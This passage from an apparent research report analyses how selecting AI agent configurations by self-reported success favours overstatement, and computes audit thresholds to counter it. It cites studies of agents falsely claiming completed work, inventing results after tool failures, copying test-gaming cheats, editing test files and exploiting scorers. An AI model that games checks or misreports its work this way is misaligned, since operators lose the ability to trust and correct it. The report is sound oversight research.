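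Ying and colleagues tried strategies developed in one scenario in nine others, and those learned under deception guidance carried over better. Gemini and Qwen each won all nine contracts with deception-guided strategies. Qwen won six with an honesty-guided strategy, still far more than the one or two that unrevised bidders won. A difference of three contracts is weak evidence that deception generalizes and honesty does not.

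The experiment resembles retention by self-report because the client acts on statements alone. But the client never finds out whether the winner delivered, so a false promise has no later consequences. This probably makes deception look more rewarding than it would be with an operator, and Ying and colleagues note that the simulation may not capture long-term reputation. Before revision, 84% to 94% of the bidders' sessions already contained at least one falsehood, even when the prompt did not mention deception, which left little room to observe honest agents becoming dishonest.

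Each bidder rewrote its own instructions once, and no population of strategies competed over time. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once almost everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot spread. One revision can show the direction in which an agent changes, but not where a population would settle. Testing the claim would take a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers and many rounds of competition.

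### The missing experiment

Each of these studies did part of a direct test. Ying and colleagues counted false claims before and after a change, Yu and colleagues selected repeatedly and checked the results on new tasks, and Hajimiri and colleagues compared an AI judge's verdicts with real outcomes. None did the full test, which would retain many configurations over many rounds, based on agents' reports in one group and verified outcomes in a matched group, and measure r in both.

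Such an experiment could start with 100 configurations that share one model but differ in their instructions, skills and scaffolds. If the models differed too, the result might depend only on which model survived. Each configuration would attempt 50 tasks that have a checkable end state and are hard enough that about half the attempts fail. Researchers would record the agent's report and the verified outcome for every attempt, and then apply three retention rules to identical copies of the population:

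- Keep the 50 configurations with the most reported successes.
- Keep the 50 with the most verified successes.
- Keep 50 at random.

Each survivor would leave two copies, and a program that sees no scores would make a small edit to one of them. The three groups would then attempt new tasks and repeat the process. The random group is needed because editing alone can change r. If the editing program tends to write instructions that encourage confident summaries, r will rise in every group, and comparing a group with the starting population would make that rise look like an effect of selection.

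Measuring r fairly takes care because it depends on which tasks fail. As the group retained by verified success improves, its remaining failures will come from harder tasks, which agents may report differently. After each round, all three groups should therefore attempt a fixed set of impossible tasks, such as changing a booking that doesn't exist. Every claim to have completed one is false, so the groups can be compared on the same failures. The results must not affect which configurations are retained, or configurations could adapt to these tasks. Agents may treat impossible tasks differently from possible tasks they fail, so researchers would need to report r for both.

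The covariance formula gives an idea of how large an effect to expect. Suppose that, across the starting configurations, verified success averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, r averages 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the two are unrelated. If both are roughly normally distributed, the first round has these expected effects:

| Retention rule | Change in average r | Change in average verified success |
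|---|---|---|
| Most reported successes | +8.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Most verified successes | 0 | +2.3 points |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, selecting by reports still improves the work, but only about half as fast as selecting by verified outcomes, and it also raises r. The 50 survivors would produce about 1,250 ordinary failures in the next round, enough to estimate average r to within about 3 points, so one round could reveal the rise. If r varied by only 5 points among the configurations, the expected rise would be about 1.3 points per round, and researchers would need several rounds or many more tasks to detect it. Each group needs 5,000 attempts per round, not counting the impossible tasks.

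Comparing the three groups would also help explain a negative or ambiguous result. If r rose by the same amount in all of them, editing would be the likely cause. If it rose under both reported and verified success but not under random retention, more capable configurations probably also overstate more. If it did not rise in the group selected by reports, the configurations might differ too little, or the copies might not inherit the tendency. Comparing r in each original and its unedited copy would distinguish between those two explanations.

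A second version could let the editing program see the scores, as prompt optimizers do. The program could then make edits aimed at raising the reported success rate, so r might rise faster than with blind edits and selection alone. Running both versions would show how much of any increase comes from choosing among existing configurations and how much from writing new ones to fit the measure.

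## How much checking removes the advantage

An operator can remove the advantage of overstating success by checking only a fraction of tasks, if it penalizes a false claim it catches more than an admitted failure. The thresholds below are original to this report. They show how much checking is needed for a given penalty and do not describe current practice.

### The audit threshold

Suppose a configuration has failed a task. If it admits the failure, it earns nothing. If it reports success, it earns credit for one success unless someone catches the claim. The catch rate, c, is the chance that someone exposes a false claim and traces it to its configuration before the retention decision. The configuration then loses the credit and a further k successes. On average, a false claim is worth

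(1 − c) − ck = 1 − c(1 + k).

Overstating beats admitting failure when this value is above zero, that is, when c is below 1/(1 + k).

| Penalty beyond the lost credit (k) | Catch rate that removes the advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |

If an operator only corrects the tally when a claim turns out to be false, k is 0. A false claim then never scores lower than an admitted failure, so overstating success raises the configuration's expected tally unless detection is certain.

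*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar condition for an agent that gains V if a reviewer accepts a bad proposal and loses L if an audit exposes it. If V is one success, L is k, and honest and misleading reports take equal effort, the condition reduces to the threshold above. If honest reports take more effort, the operator must catch more of the misleading ones. (The printed inequality reverses the two effort terms, but the payoffs behind it give this direction.) The paper assumes that the agent weighs the consequences. Selection does not require this, because the penalty lowers a configuration's score whether or not the model knows about the audits.

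With audits, a configuration's average score per task is p + (1 − p)r[1 − c(1 + k)]. At the threshold, c = 1/(1 + k), the second term is zero for any p and r, so the same catch rate works for easy and hard tasks. Less checking is enough when the more honest configuration is also more capable. In the earlier example, configuration B appeared to succeed on 75% of tasks and the more capable A on 68%. If k is 1, A scores higher once c exceeds 21%.

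### Credit for admitted failures

If an admitted failure earns partial credit h, overstating is an advantage only when c is below (1 − h)/(1 + k). With an h of 0.3 and a k of 1, the threshold is 0.7/2, or 35%, compared with 50% when admitted failures earn no credit.

Partial credit for admissions can keep an operator from deleting a useful rule. In the earlier example, a rule requiring a configuration to list unfinished work cut its false claims from 25 to 10, which lowered its apparent successes from 75 to 60. If the operator catches 40% of false claims, with the same h and k, a false claim is worth 0.2 on average and an admission 0.3. The configuration then scores 62.5 without the rule and 64 with it.

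The credit can favor configurations that decline tasks over ones that complete them. With an h of 0.3, a configuration that declines all 100 tasks scores 30, which beats one that completes 25 and reports nothing about the other 75. An operator can limit this by giving credit only when the transcript shows a real attempt.

### False alarms and hedging

An audit can also wrongly reject a real success, and the configuration then loses 1 + k successes, just as it would for a caught false claim. At the threshold, 1 + k equals 1/c, so the average loss per real success is the false-alarm rate divided by the catch rate. Auditing more tasks raises both rates by the same factor, so this loss depends only on the quality of the audit.

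The detector from Yang and colleagues catches 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flags about 2.2% of faithful ones. If it performed equally well on whole tasks, an operator who used it just often enough to reach the threshold would reduce the value of each real success by about 2.6%. The AI judge that labeled shopping runs for ReasoningBank rejected 52% of failures and 45% of successes. Using it as the auditor would reduce the value of each real success by about 87%, removing most of the reward for ability.

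A heavier penalty reduces the number of audits needed but makes each auditing mistake more harmful. Suppose an expert needs 15 minutes to audit a task and catches 90% of false claims. If a configuration reports 100 successes, a k of 1 requires 56 audits, or 14 hours of work. A k of 9 requires 11 audits, or less than three hours, but a single false alarm subtracts ten successes from the configuration's score. In a trial of 20 tasks, that could keep a good configuration from being selected.

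Heavy penalties combined with frequent audits also favor excessive caution. With a c of 50% and a k of 9, each false claim subtracts the equivalent of four successes on average. A configuration then does best by claiming only the tasks it is at least 80% likely to have completed, which leaves many of its other successes unreported. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favors omission. They propose testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one hedged too much. All three should get the same task score but different reporting scores.

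### What goes into the catch rate

For a program of audits, c is roughly a product of four shares:

c = share of tasks audited × share of false claims the audit detects × share detected before the decision × share traced to the right configuration.

Suppose an operator audits 20% of reported successes, the audit detects 87% of the false ones, 80% of the results arrive in time, and the operator traces 70% of those correctly. The catch rate c is then only 9.7%, and k must exceed 9.3 to remove the advantage. Detecting every false success in the audited sample would raise c only to 11.2%, while auditing twice as many reported successes would raise it to 19.5%.

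How the operator picks tasks to audit also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines audits that check a model's account of which factors influenced its answer. In one calculation, a simulated agent chose whatever report maximized its expected score. It reported every factor truthfully when audits were independent of the report, but when the chance of an audit was proportional to the report, it stated the true influence of only 63.1% of factors and suppressed the rest. Making a tenth of the auditing independent of the report raised truthful reporting to about 98%. Real configurations don't optimize this precisely, but selection could have a similar effect by keeping the ones whose reports attract few audits.

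An operator can skip admitted failures because they contain no false successes. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which models auditing mathematically when every audit has a cost, also allows the audit probability to vary by type of report. But the operator should choose randomly which of the tasks that count as successes to audit. Auditing only explicit claims of completeness would have missed most of Grok-4.6's misleading file reviews, because that model usually didn't mention the gap.

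### Discovery that comes too late

One objection is that operators will eventually discover false claims of success because unfinished work causes trouble. The threshold makes this objection testable. When k is 1, these discoveries remove the advantage only if operators find half of all false claims, and trace them to the right configurations, before deciding which configurations to keep.

Some faults easily meet that condition. In one session from Yang and colleagues, an agent added calls to set up missing database tables and reported that the tables would now be created in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the setup routine discarded every command. The agent was still in the session, so there was little doubt about the source of the errors. A program that crashes within the hour gives similar evidence.

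In another session, an agent had to ensure that old and new database tables had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but for some tables the code stopped before adding the indexes. The fault was discovered because a user challenged the report. It could otherwise have lasted for months, since a missing index usually slows a database without causing an error.

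By then, the configuration may have spread. Suppose two kinds of configuration appear to succeed 75% and 60% of the time, and operators copy them each week in proportion to those rates. After 12 weeks, the ratio of the first kind to the second has grown 14.6-fold. An operator who then discovers the first kind's false claims must remove 93% of its copies to restore the original ratio. If the copies behave like the skills that Seddik tracked, later corrections rarely reach them.

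Reversing a decision may not undo its influence on other agents either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit that test. Agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and in one experiment the record contained a cheat marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw it, 96% cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced this to 68%.

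Rejecting the cheat from the start worked better but did not stop all later agents from cheating. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated. These experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, and the result does not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

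Discovery also fails to remove the advantage if people blame the wrong cause. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that it was already in a pull request, although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Someone who later found the bug in the merged code might conclude that the fix did not work and change the coding instructions, which would not address the cause of the false report. Penalizing the wrong configuration acts as a false alarm. Random blame penalizes every configuration equally on average, so it gives honest ones no advantage.

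The objection therefore holds for failures that surface quickly and have an obvious source. Operators will tend to drop configurations that produce such failures, so the remaining overstatement will more often involve faults that appear late or are hard to trace.

### Laboratories selected by publication count

Scientific publishing offers a test case with both selection and penalties. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, only 10% of which are true. Labs that put in more effort produce fewer false positives but work more slowly. In the simulation, journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, so an honest null result earns nothing, like an admitted failure with an h of 0.

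At each step, the model draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the highest accumulated payoff, occasionally making small changes to the copy's methods. No lab cheats or responds to incentives. At the starting effort, the model's formulas imply that 36% of new positive results are false. A lab at the lowest effort would publish almost nine times as many positive results, and 88% of them would be false. Over a million steps, average effort fell and false discoveries multiplied.

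Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, in which labs retest published results. When a replication failed, the original lab lost 100 times the value of a publication. Replication slowed the decline in effort, but effort still collapsed even when half of all studies were replications. With a penalty that large, catching about 1% of false findings should have been enough to remove their average advantage.

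They attribute this to selection favoring the top performers rather than the average. In a simpler version without evolution, careful labs could score higher on average than careless ones once replication was common enough. But some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and those labs had the highest scores.

The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose half the configurations in use report honestly and half overstate, and each completes 10 of 20 tasks. The overstating ones falsely report 5 of their 10 failures as successes. With a c of 20% and a k of 9, checking is well above the threshold, and overstating lowers a configuration's average score from 10 to 5. But about a third of the overstating configurations (0.8 to the fifth power) escape detection and score 15, so an operator who keeps only the top tenth of all configurations will keep only overstating ones.

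The operator could test each configuration on 200 tasks, after which only about 2% of the overstating configurations would outscore the honest ones. Extra tasks make the wrong choice less likely when audits are above the threshold, although they made it more likely without audits. Alternatively, the operator could choose at random among configurations that no audit has caught. Overstating ones would then make up 25% of those kept after the 20-task trial. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) describes a similar remedy for science.

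Late discovery probably weakened replication in the original model too, although Smaldino and McElreath do not give this as a reason. A lab lasts about 100 steps on average. If half of all studies are replications, the whole population can carry out at most 5,000 replications in that time. Each one tests a result chosen at random from a literature of up to a million, so most false findings would still be untested when their lab disappeared.

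FORRT's *The natural selection of bad science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that an independent replication of the model's results succeeded, with one exception.

The comparison between labs and agents fails in several ways. A lab's false positive is an honest error that nobody can recognize at the time, but an operator can often check an agent's task the same day. Low effort also lets a lab run more studies, so careless labs would keep some advantage even if false findings earned nothing. An operator controls the penalty and can withdraw every copy of a configuration at once, which no scientific institution can do to a research method. Operators can also score verified outcomes directly, while scientists have only further studies. The model is closest to agent work in which operators copy only the configurations that look best and are slow to learn which ones actually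 succeeded.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of the end state | Share of tasks audited | Faults that appear after the audit |
| Records kept by the environment | Detection and tracing | Effects outside the record |
| Hidden tests before acceptance | Detection before the decision | Requirements without a test |
| Removing flagged candidates from the parent pool | Size of the penalty (k) | Candidates that nobody flags |
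| Credit for honest failure reports | Value of an admission (h) | Failures the agent does not notice |

Records kept by the environment can also prevent false claims. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a tool's failure honestly when told about it, but mostly invented results when nothing in their input indicated the failure. A service that returns an explicit error therefore lowers r before any audit. The calendar service that Xu and colleagues simulated instead confirmed meetings while ignoring the list of participants.

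Hidden tests help only if they stay hidden and match the request. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, measured how often agents took shortcuts before it added defenses. The rates were 2.4% to 19.4% for editing test files and 4.6% to 20.5% for reading the project's version history, which can contain the answer. The system now withholds the tests until grading, reverses edits to test files and hides the history while the agent works. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds that a test result is trustworthy only if the instructions are clear and the tests measure what was requested. It also found that low solve rates are partly due to badly specified tasks. Audits based on tests may therefore raise the most false alarms on the tasks that look hardest.

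Removing a flagged candidate is the largest penalty that selection allows, because the candidate then leaves no copies. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program that evolves algorithms and removes flagged candidates. A coding agent modifies an earlier program, an evaluator scores the result, and a second agent inspects the code for tricks that exploit the scoring. The test task was to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Every search was limited to 40 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

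| Model | Second agent inspects? | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

The stronger model lost a quarter of its candidates to inspection. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection improved that model's search, but its best valid scores were equal with and without it. Inspection had only drawbacks for the weaker model, which never exploited the scoring. Each condition had only two runs, so the small differences mean little.

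The benefit of inspection was knowing which result to believe. Without it, the stronger model's search reported scores above 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues could discard these afterwards because any total above 3 was clearly invalid, but a cutoff like this would not help an operator catch a false score that looks plausible.

Experiments on honest failure reporting have used both instructions and training. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models 100 tasks on which a tool had already failed, and collected 3,600 responses. False-success rates were much lower under a structured reporting policy, and most responses remained useful. This is encouraging for operators, who can add such a policy without training a model. However, the tasks all involved failures that were already known.

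Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied training that rewards only correct answers. In their main task, a model had to combine four numbers to reach a target number. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters 19 times by the same method, and the resulting models falsely claimed success in 2% to 59% of their failures. When training doesn't reward admitting failure, r can therefore depend largely on chance.

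Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behavior on failed answers. The average rate of false claims fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the model also solved slightly more problems. Smaller models lost some accuracy with the same penalty. In separate coding experiments, directly rewarding the model for admitting failure could increase or restore admissions, but only while the model still sometimes made them. Selection has the same limit, because giving credit for admitted failures has no effect if no configuration in the pool admits any.

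A reward for honesty on one kind of task may also fail to carry over to another, as the GPT-5.6 models' file reviews suggest.

### Tasks with no cheap truth

For some work, c stays low whatever the operator intends. The surest way to check a security review that found no problems is to repeat it. A legal opinion or a research plan may prove wrong only years later, if ever. Smyth and colleagues point out that as tasks become harder or more tedious, finishing them takes more effort, while claiming to have finished still takes little. Work that takes more effort to do usually also takes more effort to audit.

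Auditing every task may not be enough in such cases. If experts detect only 30% of false claims, c cannot exceed 30%, and k must be above 2.3 even with a full audit. Experts also reject good work. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. Even if reviewers this strict caught every false claim, each real success would lose about a third of its value at the threshold.

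An operator can still check parts of the work. A transcript shows whether an agent opened the files it claims to have reviewed, but not whether it understood them. The operator can also plant known defects, as Smyth and colleagues did, and count how many the agent reports. This gives a high catch rate on the planted defects but reveals little about kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. Delaying the retention decision until results are known also raises c, but slows improvement.

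When none of these is practical, further reports of success add little evidence about which configuration completes the task. The operator would do better to choose by cost or by verified results on similar tasks.
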